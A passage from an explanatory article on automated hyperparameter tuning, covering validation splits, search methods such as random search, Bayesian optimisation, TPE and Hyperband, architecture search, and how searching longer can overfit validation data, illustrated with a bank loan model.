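# Automated hyperparameter and model tuning, and its effect on the reliability of learned systems

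## What is tuned, and what would make the result reliable?

Hyperparameter optimisation, or tuning, is the automated search for good settings of a machine-learning algorithm. These settings, called hyperparameters, are set before the algorithm fits a model to examples, and include how large the model may grow, how fast it learns and how heavily to penalise complexity. A tuning program trains many versions of the model under different settings, scores each on data kept out of training, and returns the one with the best score.

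Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, trace the idea of automated tuning to the statistics of experimental design in the 1950s. Its effects can be large. For example, it raised the self-play win rate of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, from 50% to 66.5%. The model that scores best in such a search may still be unreliable, depending on what the score measures.

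### Weights, hyperparameters and trials

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans, 15% of which ended in default. Each record lists the loan's outcome and details about the borrower, such as income, existing debts and years in work. The bank wants a classifier, a model that takes a new application and returns a probability of default. The bank then compares that probability with a threshold to get a yes or no.

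The learning algorithm fits a model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as the settings allow. In a neural network those numbers are called weights, and the word can also refer to the fitted numbers of any model, such as the split points in a decision tree. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these fitted numbers, which are an output of the learning algorithm, from the hyperparameters, which are an input to it.

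Gradient-boosted trees are a common choice for tabular data like the bank's. The algorithm grows small decision trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. Its hyperparameters include the number of trees, the maximum depth of each tree, the share of records and columns each tree may use, and a learning rate that shrinks every tree's contribution. For the xgboost package, Bischl and colleagues give typical ranges of 1 to 5,000 trees, depths of 1 to 20, and learning rates from 0.0001 to 1. The settings interact. For example, a smaller learning rate usually needs more trees.

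A neural network also has a learning rate, but there it sets the size of each adjustment to the weights during training. Other settings include the penalty on large weights, the number of passes through the data, and the architecture, meaning the number, type and connections of the layers. Automated search over the architecture is called neural architecture search and has its own methods. Some hyperparameters apply only when other hyperparameters have certain values. For example, the width of the fourth layer has no meaning in a network with three layers.

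A configuration is one complete assignment of values, such as 800 trees of depth 4 with a learning rate of 0.05. The search space is the set of configurations that the search may try, and a trial consists of training and scoring one of them. People choose the search space, and their choice affects how well the tuned model performs. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. After tuning, logistic regression, a simple classifier, reached 91.56% accuracy, against 92.22% for the best convolutional neural network in the comparison. One reason it came close was that the search space included ways of turning the text into features, which other researchers had fixed in advance.

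### Training, validation and test data

Fitting the hyperparameters on the same data as the weights fails because many hyperparameters exist to limit how closely the model fits that data. Franceschi and colleagues show this for the penalty on large weights in logistic regression. If the training objective is minimised over the weights and penalty together, the penalty drops to the smallest value in the search space, whatever the data. The bank's trees would have the same problem. With enough depth, a tree can put nearly every past borrower in their own leaf and get the training loans almost perfectly right, but that is little evidence of how well it will predict the next applicant's outcome.

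So the bank randomly divides its records into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. It fits every configuration on the training loans, then compares them by their performance on the validation loans, called the validation score. It uses the test loans only once, at the end, to get a test score for the winning configuration.

Bischl and colleagues demonstrate why the third set is necessary. In their example, a classifier ignores its input and guesses at random between two equally common classes, and the hyperparameter being tuned has no effect. The true error is 50% in every trial, but the best validation score will still look better than chance because the tuner selects the trial with the luckiest guesses. This gap grows with the number of trials and shrinks with the size of the validation set. With 100 trials on 100 validation cases, the winner would get about 62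 or 63 right on average, but its expected accuracy on fresh test data would still be 50%.

A holdout split divides the records once, into a training set and a validation set. Loans in the validation set can't be used for training, which makes the model a little worse than it could be, but a small validation set gives a noisy score. The score also depends on which records fall in which set, which is one reason why, according to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), the estimate from one split can have a high variance.

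k-fold cross-validation uses the data more fully. The bank would pool its 8,000 non-test loans and cut them into, say, five parts of 1,600. It trains on four parts, scores on the fifth, repeats this until each part has had its turn, and averages the five errors. The price is five fits per trial instead of one. The average is steadier than a single score, but its variance does not fall to a fifth, since the training sets overlap and the five errors are not independent. As rules of thumb, Bischl and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation below about 500 records, five or ten folds up to about 50,000, and a simple holdout beyond that.

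All of this assumes that the records are independent draws from one population, which often isn't true. If the bank plans to use the model on next year's applicants, it should train on earlier loans and validate on later ones. If it plans to open in new cities, it should hold out whole cities. A random split would test the model on an easier task than the one the bank needs it for.

### The search problem

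Write λ for a configuration and Λ for the search space. What the bank cares about is the generalisation error, the expected loss on a new case:

GE(λ) = E[ L(y, f(x; λ)) ]

Here f(x; λ) is the prediction for application x from the model that the algorithm produces under configuration λ, y is the true outcome, and L is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expectation runs over all the applicants the bank might meet, so nobody can compute it. The search works with an estimate instead, the average error over the k validation folds (with a holdout split, k is 1):

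c(λ) = (1/k) · [ e₁(λ) + … + eₖ(λ) ]

The tuning problem is then to find

λ* = arg min c(λ), over all λ in Λ

that is, the configuration in the search space with the lowest estimated error. Bischl and colleagues state the problem in essentially this form, as do Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

Computing each value of c takes at least one full training run. Franceschi and colleagues report that training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the small CIFAR-10 dataset takes more than two hours on one rented cloud machine. Usually no formula links λ to c, so the search has to proceed by trials. The configuration with the best validation score so far is called the incumbent, and the search normally returns the current incumbent when the budget runs out.

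The estimate is noisy. If a model's true error is 10%, its measured error on 2,000 validation loans has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), so a difference of 0.3 points between two models may be luck. Testing both models on the same loans cancels only part of the noise, and the random seed of the training run adds more. Many search algorithms ignore the noise or rely on enough folds to average it out. That does no harm as long as the estimates rank the configurations correctly. When they don't, a long search can end with a configuration whose true error is higher than that of one it ranked best earlier, which Schneider and colleagues call overtuning.

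c(λ) is also the only information about the model's quality that reaches the search. Whatever the score leaves out has no say in which configuration wins, and accuracy leaves out plenty. With 15% of borrowers defaulting, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 85% accurate and worthless to the bank. Bischl and colleagues therefore advise choosing the measure by what each kind of mistake costs in practice. Because the search needs only the value of c, almost any number that someone can compute will do. It can even be several numbers, in which case the result is a Pareto front, a set of models none of which can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. The usual case is still a single number.

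### What reliability consists of

Before it lends money on the model's predictions, the bank would want to know several things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Property | What it means for the loan model | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new data of the same kind | Correct predictions for unseen applicants who resemble past ones | Error on the test set |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Correct predictions when the applicants or the economy change | Error on data from another period, place or source, next to the ordinary test error |
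| Adversarial robustness | Small deliberate changes to an application do not flip the prediction | Accuracy after an attack program has looked for the most damaging change within a size limit |
| Calibration | Of the applicants with a stated risk of 20%, about 20% default | Average gap between stated probabilities and observed rates, group by group |
| Stability under retraining | A refit gives the same applicant the same answer | Share of predictions that change with a new random seed or a fresh sample of training data |
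| Interpretability | A person can follow how the inputs lead to the prediction | Counts of features, rules or leaves, or tests with human readers; no single measure has general acceptance |

A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Suppose a well-calibrated model has every stated probability above 50% replaced by 99% and every one below by 1%. With the threshold at 50%, its yes-or-no predictions and accuracy stay the same, but its probabilities are no longer reliable. Similarly, if two models each misclassify 10% of applicants and their mistakes fall on different people, they disagree about 20% of all applicants, yet the bank cannot choose between them on accuracy. A training pipeline is called underspecified if it can return many models with equal held-out performance but different behaviour elsewhere.

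The word "robustness" covers at least two rows of the table. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, identifies two main branches in the literature. One covers adversarial attacks, and the other covers natural changes in the data, studied under overlapping names such as distribution shift and out-of-distribution data. An applicant who slightly understates a debt to get past the threshold is an example of the first, and a recession is an example of the second. A claim that a model is robust therefore needs to specify what the model is robust to.

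Researchers also disagree about what counts as robustness. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines it as consistency between training and test performance, and accepts that a model that does badly on both is robust. By that standard, a loan model with 40% error in both good years and a recession is more robust than one whose error rises from 10% to 15%, though a bank would choose the second. The gap between training and test performance is therefore useful only alongside the error itself. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) attributes differences between research communities more to what people want "robustness" to mean than to conflicting theory or evidence.

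Some training methods have a hyperparameter for robustness. In distributionally robust optimisation, which fits the model to the worst case in a set of plausible populations, it controls how wide that set is. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives error bounds in which each hyperparameter trades lower sensitivity to shift against the drawbacks of stronger regularisation, which restrains the model more. The best setting therefore depends on how large a shift the bank expects, and validation loans from the same years as the training loans give no information about the size of that shift.

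*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates two senses of interpretability: transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws further information out of a model after training. A transparent loan model might be one decision tree of depth 4. It has at most 16 leaves, and a loan officer can trace any application through at most four questions. A boosted model of 800 such trees has up to 12,800 leaves. Each tree is still readable, but nobody can work through the sum by hand. Depth and number of trees are both hyperparameters, so a search for accuracy determines how readable the chosen model is as a side effect.

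For the boosted model, the bank would have to use a post-hoc method. These methods commonly produce an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to the output. An attribution might show, for example, that existing debt raised this applicant's risk the most. According to *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022), such methods build a simplified model of the relation between feature values and predictions, and present that as the explanation. In the terms of *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), it describes how the model behaved and why, but not how the model functions. An approximation can be good enough for a purpose, even though an explanation completely faithful to the black box would have to be the black box. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) reports that some critics reject the whole pursuit for that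 reason. But the explanation alone doesn't show the bank where the approximation fails. The single tree avoids this problem because the officer reads the model that produces the decision.

A search that ranks its trials by validation accuracy estimates the first property in the table but measures none of the other five. Those five may still improve or worsen as the first improves.

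## How do automated search algorithms choose a configuration?

The bank cannot train its loan model under every configuration in the search space, because a setting such as the learning rate can take infinitely many values, so it needs a rule for choosing a limited number to try. The simplest rules fix the list in advance. More elaborate ones use the scores so far to choose the next configuration, or stop a trial early when its first results look poor.

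### Grid search and random search

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. With three learning rates and three values for the share of columns each tree may use, the bank would run nine trials. The number of trials grows quickly as hyperparameters are added. With four values each, four hyperparameters need 256 trials and seven need 16,384.

Random search draws each configuration independently from a distribution that the user chooses. For learning rates, users usually choose a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten the same share of the trials. Drawing rates evenly between 0.0001 and 1 would instead put 90% of them above 0.1.

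Suppose the learning rate strongly affects the loan model's score and the column share barely does. The nine grid trials test only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, use this argument to explain why grids do badly when a few hyperparameters account for most of the variation in the score, a condition they call low effective dimensionality.

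Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search by training small neural networks on eight image-classification tasks, most of them variants of a set of handwritten digits, with seven hyperparameters to tune. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had used about 100 trials on average. Bergstra and Bengio then estimated how strongly the score depended on each hyperparameter, and found that between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the dataset. The learning rate mattered on every dataset, the penalty on large weights on some, and the number of hidden units on others, so a grid designed for one dataset would have been a poor choice for another.

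Random search still needs more trials when the search space is larger. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, the number of trials random search needed to beat the grids consistently rose from 8 to 32. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than the narrower search had. Bergstra and Bengio concede that grid search is reliable with one or two hyperparameters.

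A common rule of thumb says that 60 random trials are enough. It comes from a short calculation. If good configurations make up a share p of the search space, measured by how often the search would draw them, then the chance that at least one of T trials is good is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If random search tries 60 configurations independently, the probability that at least one is in the best 5% of the space is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This holds for any number of hyperparameters, but the best 5% is defined by rank, so most of it may be mediocre if only a tiny region of the space works well. Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which every important hyperparameter must fall in the correct half of its range. With three important hyperparameters, each trial has a 1/8 chance of success, and it takes 23 trials to have a 95% chance of at least one success. With ten, by the same formula, it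 takes about 3,070. The calculation also gives only the probability that the search tries a good configuration. If the validation scores are noisy, the search may try a good configuration and return a different one.

Random draws can leave gaps as well. Four random trials on two hyperparameters have only about a 9% chance of landing in four different quarters of the space. Quasi-random sequences, such as Sobol sequences, spread the trials more evenly while still giving each hyperparameter many distinct values. In a simulation by Bergstra and Bengio, Sobol sequences hit a target that filled 1% of the space more often than random draws did, by a few percentage points. Franceschi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Bousquet and colleagues in which quasi-random methods consistently did better than random search on deep-learning tasks, but say they know of no theoretical result that explains the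 advantage.

### Bayesian optimisation

If 30 trials have shown that every learning rate above 0.5 does badly, random search is as likely as before to draw another one. Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results. It fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the validation error of configurations nobody has tried. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train and score a few configurations, usually random ones.
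2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
3. Use the surrogate to compute an acquisition function, a number for how worthwhile it would be to try a given configuration.
4. Train and score the configuration with the highest value.
5. Add the result to the record and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process. It gives each untried configuration a normal distribution over the validation error, with mean m and standard deviation s. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the errors of two configurations should resemble each other, given how close their settings are. The standard deviation s is small near a configuration the search has already tried and large far from all of them.

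The acquisition function has to weigh a low predicted error against the chance of learning something. A search that always picked the lowest m would tend to settle in the first good region it found, and one that always picked the highest s would waste trials on regions that are merely unfamiliar. Expected improvement, the most common compromise, asks by how much a trial would beat the incumbent on average. Let f* be the lowest validation error so far. If a new configuration turns out to have error Y, the improvement is f* − Y when that is positive and zero otherwise. Averaging over the surrogate's normal distribution gives

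EI = (f* − m) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (f* − m) / s

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

Suppose the bank's best validation error is 0.20. The surrogate predicts an error of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.005 for candidate A, and an error of 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.04 for candidate B.

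For A, z = 2 and EI = 0.01 × 0.977 + 0.005 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0100.

For B, z = −0.25 and EI = −0.01 × 0.401 + 0.04 × 0.387 ≈ 0.0115.

The search tries B next, even though the surrogate predicts B is worse than the incumbent. A is almost certain to improve the error by about one percentage point, while B has only a 40% chance of improving it at all, but the gain could be several points. If B's standard deviation were 0.03 instead of 0.04, its expected improvement would drop to about 0.0076 and the search would choose A.

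Other acquisition functions can rank the same candidates differently. Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain, so it would choose A, which has a 98% chance of improvement against 40% for the other candidate. The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of s from m and picks the candidate with the lowest result, so the user has to choose how much weight to give uncertainty. Expected improvement needs no such setting, which is one reason it is popular.

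Franceschi and colleagues compare Bayesian optimisation with random search on a problem much like the bank's. They tuned two penalties in xgboost to predict a yes-or-no outcome on a direct-marketing dataset. Bayesian optimisation consistently found better settings across 50 random seeds. However, tuning two numerical hyperparameters is close to an ideal case for a Gaussian process.

Fitting a Gaussian process surrogate takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials, so it becomes impractical after a few thousand. The kernel assumes that similar settings give similar errors, but similarity is hard to define for categorical settings and for settings that exist only in some configurations. Some of the surrogate's uncertainty comes from a lack of nearby trials, which another trial will reduce, and the rest comes from the random seed of the training run, which another trial does little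 to resolve. A surrogate that does not distinguish the two can send the search back to a region just because its scores are erratic.

Bayesian optimisation is also designed to run one trial at a time. If the bank has ten machines free and runs the ten configurations with the highest expected improvement, those configurations may be nearly identical. One remedy is to choose the first configuration, assume its trial returned the error the surrogate predicted, refit the surrogate, and then choose the second. This assumed result lowers the surrogate's uncertainty around the first configuration, which moves the next choice elsewhere.

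### Parzen estimators, random forests and CMA-ES

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which configurations tend to go with low errors and which with high ones, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the error from the configuration. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues introduced TPE in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* for neural networks with dozens of settings, some of which exist only when the network has enough layers. Many searches in Optuna and Hyperopt, two widely used tuning packages, use TPE.

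Suppose the bank has run 40 trials. TPE puts the six with the lowest validation error (the best 15%) in one group and the other 34 in a second. It then estimates a probability density for each group, l(λ) for the best trials and g(λ) for the rest, by placing a small bell curve on every trial and adding these curves to a broad one that covers the whole range. TPE draws candidates from l and trains a model with the candidate that has the highest ratio l(λ)/g(λ). If good trials cluster around a learning rate of 0.05 and few bad ones do, the next trial will probably use a learning rate close to 0.05.

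Bergstra and colleagues derived this ratio from expected improvement. Writing γ for the share of trials in the good group, they showed that

EI is proportional to 1 / ( γ + (1 − γ) · g(λ)/l(λ) )

so the candidate with the highest ratio also has the highest expected improvement. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, points out that within TPE's assumptions this is the same as probability of improvement. TPE uses one density for the whole good group, so it treats a configuration that just made the cut like the best one found. The size of the expected gain, given that there is one, is then equal for every candidate, and only the probability of a gain can separate them. As with candidates A and B, that rule favours safe bets, and TPE tends to search locally.

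The split between the groups affects how local the search is. On a synthetic test function with several valleys, Watanabe compared a fixed 15% split with a rule that shrinks the proportion of configurations in the good group as trials accumulate. After 100 trials, the good group has 15 configurations under the fixed split and 3 under the shrinking rule. The search found the region of the optimum after about 100 trials with the shrinking rule and about 500 with the fixed split. This result comes from one function, but it shows that the tuner's own settings can matter as much as the choice of method.

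In exchange, TPE's running time grows in proportion to the number of trials rather than to its cube, and TPE can handle settings that exist only in some configurations. But the original version estimates the density of each hyperparameter separately, so it misses interactions. In the bank's boosted trees, a low learning rate works with many trees and a higher one with fewer. The good trials would therefore include both low and high rates, and both large and small numbers of trees, and TPE could then propose a low rate with few trees, which works poorly. The review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) reports that Gaussian processes do better when interactions are strong. Later versions of TPE can estimate one joint density over all the hyperparameters, which partly solves this problem.

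SMAC, another widely used tuner, keeps the loop of Bayesian optimisation but replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predict the validation error from the settings. Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of past trials. The average of their predictions serves as m, and the spread of the predictions serves as s. Trees handle categorical settings as easily as numerical ones, and fitting them takes little computation even with thousands of trials. However, their measure of uncertainty is cruder than that of a Gaussian process. In a region with no trials, all the trees may predict the value of the nearest trial, which makes s small even though the error there is uncertain.

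CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, has no surrogate. It keeps a multivariate normal distribution over the search space, draws a batch of configurations from it, scores them, and moves the distribution towards the best. Franceschi and colleagues give the update of the mean as a weighted average of the best M configurations:

μ(next) = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_M λ_M

In a batch of ten, a common default is to keep the best five and weight them 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. CMA-ES also uses these five to re-estimate the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the distribution. If the good configurations lie along a diagonal, with low learning rates paired with many trees, the distribution stretches in that direction and more of the next batch falls along the diagonal. CMA-ES can therefore learn interactions that the original TPE misses. It uses only the order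 of the scores within each batch, so an extremely bad trial does no more harm than an ordinary bad one. However, it is designed for continuous settings and needs enough trials per batch to estimate the matrix.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on the same task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, which also tests language models as tuners. They tuned 14 hyperparameters of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each method was run with three random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run and five minutes per trial. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of held-out text (lower is better). The starting configuration scored about 0.991. On average, random search lowered this to 0.9873, CMA-ES to 0.9785, SMAC to 0.9778 and TPE to 0.9768.

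All three adaptive methods clearly beat random search here, but the differences among them are too small to rank them from three seeds on one task. The results of CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741, better than any other classical run, to 0.9829. The best method might well be different for another model.

### Stopping poor trials early

The methods described so far run every trial to completion. This is wasteful for a neural network, because a configuration that will end badly often looks bad after a few epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers who tune by hand watch the early results and stop hopeless runs, and successive halving automates this.

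Successive halving starts many configurations on a small budget, keeps the best fraction, gives those a larger budget, and repeats. Suppose a full training run takes 27 epochs and the algorithm keeps one configuration in three. It trains 27 random configurations for 1 epoch each. The best 9 continue to 3 epochs, the best 3 to 9, and the last one to 27. If each configuration resumes from where it stopped, the search takes 27 + 9 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 18 = 81 epochs. Training all 27 configurations fully would take 27 × 27 = 729 epochs.

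The budget can also be the number of training records or cross-validation folds, instead of epochs. Franceschi and colleagues report validation errors for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, trained on growing subsets of the handwritten digits. The ranking of the configurations stayed fairly stable as the subsets grew, so even a small subset was a useful guide.

The saving depends on the rankings staying stable during training. A low learning rate, for instance, typically reduces the error slowly at first but may end with a lower error than a high one. If such a configuration ranks 15th of 27 after one epoch, successive halving discards it before its final error is known. Strong regularisation can have the same effect. Successive halving thus favours settings that learn quickly, whether or not the user wants that.

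Starting with more epochs protects slow starters but leaves fewer configurations to compare, and the user seldom knows in advance which matters more. Hyperband runs several versions of successive halving, called brackets, that differ in how early they start to discard. For the 27-epoch example, a standard schedule looks like this:

| Bracket | Trained to 1 epoch | To 3 epochs | To 9 epochs | To 27 epochs | Total epochs, with resuming |
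|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 81 |
| | – | 12 | 4 | 1 | 78 |
| | – | – | 6 | 2 | 90 |
| No early stopping | – | – | – | 4 | 108 |

The last bracket is plain random search with four full trials, so it cannot eliminate a slow starter early. The third bracket gives a slow starter nine epochs to catch up before the first elimination. The whole schedule uses 357 epochs, still less than half of the 729. But Hyperband protects a slow starter only if the random draw puts it in one of these two brackets. If good slow starters are rare, the four full trials will probably include none.

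Successive halving also leaves machines idle when trials run in parallel. All 27 trials must finish their first epoch before the algorithm can pick the best nine, so fast machines wait for slow ones, and only one machine has work at the last stage. The asynchronous version, ASHA, promotes a configuration as soon as it ranks in the top third of those that have reached its stage so far. Some promotions are mistakes, because better configurations arrive later, but every machine stays busy. According to Franceschi and colleagues, ASHA often does much better in practice than the synchronous versions.

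Hyperband draws configurations at random and does not use earlier results to choose new ones. BOHB, a combination of Bayesian optimisation and Hyperband by Falkner and colleagues (2018), keeps Hyperband's brackets but draws new configurations from a TPE-style model once it has enough results. In a comparison on neural-network tuning that Franceschi and colleagues reproduce, Hyperband was ahead early because it returned usable configurations long before random search or TPE had finished their first full trials. TPE later caught up with Hyperband, while BOHB shared Hyperband's early lead and finished at about TPE's level.

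### Changing the settings during a run

Each method described so far looks for one fixed configuration. But the best learning rate at the start of training is often too high for the end. Population-based training adjusts the settings while the models train.

Suppose the population has ten networks with different random weights and settings. All ten train for five epochs, and then the algorithm compares their validation scores. It overwrites the two worst networks with copies of two of the best, including their weights and settings. It then changes each copy's settings slightly, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and all ten train for another five epochs. Jaderberg and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2017, suggested replacing the worst 20% each round with random picks from the best 20%.

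The search produces a trained model and a schedule of settings, such as a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell in steps to 0.002. With enough machines, the networks can train in parallel, so the search takes little longer than one training run. Franceschi and colleagues note that the method was devised for difficult cases such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

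Population-based training selects settings by their effect over the next few epochs, so it favors short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate usually improves the validation score at once, even when keeping it high for longer would have led to a better final model. Networks whose rate is cut early then score higher, and their copies replace the rest of the population. Copying weights also requires the networks to have the same shape, so the number and width of layers normally have to stay fixed.

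### Searching over architectures

Neural architecture search tunes the structure of a network. This involves many choices that depend on one another. Most are discrete, such as whether a layer should be a convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels, or a pooling layer, which summarises them.

Evolutionary search suits this kind of space because it only needs a way to make small changes to a network and a way to score the result. It begins with a population of random architectures, trains each one, and records its validation score. It then repeatedly picks a few architectures at random, copies the best of them, changes one layer or connection in the copy, trains it, and adds it to the population. Each time, it also removes one member to keep the population size constant. Some versions remove the oldest member rather than the worst, so an architecture that got a lucky score drops out after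 a while, and its line continues only if its descendants also score well when trained from scratch.

Evolutionary search requires a full or partial training run for each candidate, and a search may need thousands. It isn't always clear that evolution justifies this much computation, because random search has proved a strong baseline in architecture search. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that this is because years of experiments on a few well-known benchmarks have led researchers to design search spaces in which good architectures are common. If so, much of the credit for the results belongs to the people who designed the space.

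DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, builds one large network that contains all the options and learns how much of each to use, instead of training the candidates separately. It searches for a cell, a small block of layers that the final network repeats many times. Each connection in the cell has a list of possible operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step, or a skip connection that passes the input on unchanged.

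A choice from a list has no gradient, meaning that there is no way to compute how the error would respond to a slightly different choice. DARTS therefore relaxes the choice into a mixture. Each operation o on a connection gets a number α_o, and the output of the connection is a weighted sum of all the operations:

output(x) = Σ p_o · o(x), with p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

The shares p_o are positive and add up to 1. If the convolution has α = 1.2, the pooling step 0.4 and the skip connection 0.1, their shares are 56%, 25% and 19%. Raising one α a little shifts the mixture a little, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each α that the algorithm can follow.

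The search then alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights to reduce the loss on the training data and adjusting the α values to reduce the loss on the validation data. Keeping the two datasets separate matters for the same reason as with any other hyperparameter. In principle, each change to the α values should be judged with weights fully trained for it. DARTS approximates this by using the current weights, or the weights after one more training step. When the search ends, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

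One search takes about as much computation as training one large network, although all the candidate operations have to fit in memory together. The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that an operation's share in the mixture reflects how well it would work without the others, even though they were all trained together and share the surrounding layers. The second is that little is lost when a single operation replaces the mixture. In the example with shares of 56%, 25% and 19%, the final network drops 44% of the mixture that the search scored. Both assumptions can fail, sometimes so badly that DARTS picks useless architectures.

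### Tuning small models to set up large ones

A single training run for the largest language models takes months and costs millions of dollars, so a developer can afford only one and cannot compare configurations at full size. A practical alternative is to tune a small version of the model and use the resulting settings to train the full-size one.

Hyperparameters tuned on a small model, such as the learning rate, do not work well when copied directly to a larger one. In a layer with n inputs, each output is a sum of n products of inputs and weights. Adam, a standard training algorithm for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. These small changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step moves the output by an amount proportional to n times the learning rate. If the model becomes 16 times wider, the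 same learning rate moves the outputs about 16 times as far. A rate that was ideal for the small model can therefore make training the large one unstable.

The maximal update parametrisation (μP) corrects for this. It divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the factor by which the width has grown, and it has matching rules for the initial weights and the output layer. These rules are meant to make one training step change every layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. For example, a developer might find that a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256. At a width of 4,096, they would enter 0.01 again, and μP would divide it by 16 to give 0.000625 for the hidden layers. The best value to enter should stay roughly the same, so dozens of trials on the small model can replace trials that would be too expensive on the large one.

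The argument concerns width, but more layers, larger batches or a longer training run can also move the best learning rate, and each needs its own correction or tests. Settings that limit overfitting transfer less reliably, because the right amount of regularization depends on the model's size relative to its data. A small model that barely fits its training text needs no regularization, so tuning it doesn't show how much a model 100 times larger would need.

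Hyperparameter scaling laws take an empirical route to the same end. Instead of rescaling the model so that the best setting stays constant, the developer measures how the best setting moves with size and extends the trend. A typical form is a power law,

η = a · N^(−b) · D^c

where η is the best learning rate, N the number of parameters in the model, D the amount of training data, and a, b and c are constants fitted to many small runs. Suppose that, with the amount of data held fixed, the best rate is 0.008 for a model with 10 million parameters and 0.004 for one with 80 million. The rate has halved while the model has grown eightfold, which makes b equal to 1/3. Two more halvings bring us to 0.001 for a model with 5.12 billion parameters.

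Extrapolating the best learning rate has some precedent, since the training loss of language models often follows a power law in the amount of data. But the trend in the best learning rate is harder to measure, because quite different rates near the optimum give almost the same loss. This makes the position of each minimum uncertain, and small errors in the fitted slope lead to larger errors the further the trend is extrapolated. The fitted constants are also specific to a particular architecture, training algorithm and kind of data.

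With either method, the developer compares settings only on small models and trains the large model once. If the large model trains smoothly and reaches the expected loss, the developer knows that the settings were adequate, but not whether others would have been better. And if the settings affect some property other than the loss differently at large scale than at small scale, the small trials will not reveal the difference.

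### The score as the only guide

These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in the order in which they try configurations, but each returns the configuration with the best score on the supplied measure. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, for example, many configurations of the language model crashed because they needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory allowed for training. Every crashed trial received a penalty score of 100, when ordinary scores were close to 1. Random search, which ignores scores when it picks a configuration, crashed in 56% of its trials, while TPE crashed in 11%. TPE was given no direct information about memory use, but the penalty made the score depend on it, so the search moved away from configurations that used too much.

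The bank could use the same method to steer a search away from poorly calibrated models, or run a search with several scores at once.

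## Does searching longer overfit the validation data?

A longer search is more likely to find a good configuration, but also more likely to find one that scored well on the validation data by luck. Luck inflates the winning score in almost every search, but it leads to a worse model much less often. How often it does depends more on the data and the scoring than on the number of trials.

### The best of many scores

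Suppose 100 configurations all have a true accuracy of 85%, and the search scores each of them on 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of one score is

s = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 1.13 percentage points

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.51 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner's expected score is therefore 85 + 2.51 × 1.13, or about 87.8%, although it would get 85% on fresh data, like every other configuration.

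The effect grows slowly with the number of trials. Under the same assumptions, the expected best score is 86.7% for 10 trials, 88.7% for 1,000 and 89.3% for 10,000. Adding validation data reduces the effect faster. With 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, the standard error halves and the expected best score from 100 trials is about 86.4%.

In *GeNeX*, Pintelas and Livieris (2026) derive a general limit on this optimism. If a search checks the validation score M times, the best score exceeds the best true performance by at most s · √(2 ln M) on average. For 100 checks, that is 3.4 points. They also count checks that people tend to forget, because a neural network's training program often checks the validation score after every epoch and keeps the best version. With 50 epochs each, 100 runs make 5,000 checks, which raises the limit to 4.7 points. Their derivation supports the formula only as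 an upper limit, although they describe it as the least growth to expect.

The real effect is usually well below that ceiling because all the configurations face the same validation examples. Some examples are easy for every model and some have wrong labels that no good model would reproduce. If the validation set happens to contain many easy examples, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations gives one of them an advantage. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations, and m the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values (2.51 for N = 100). Then

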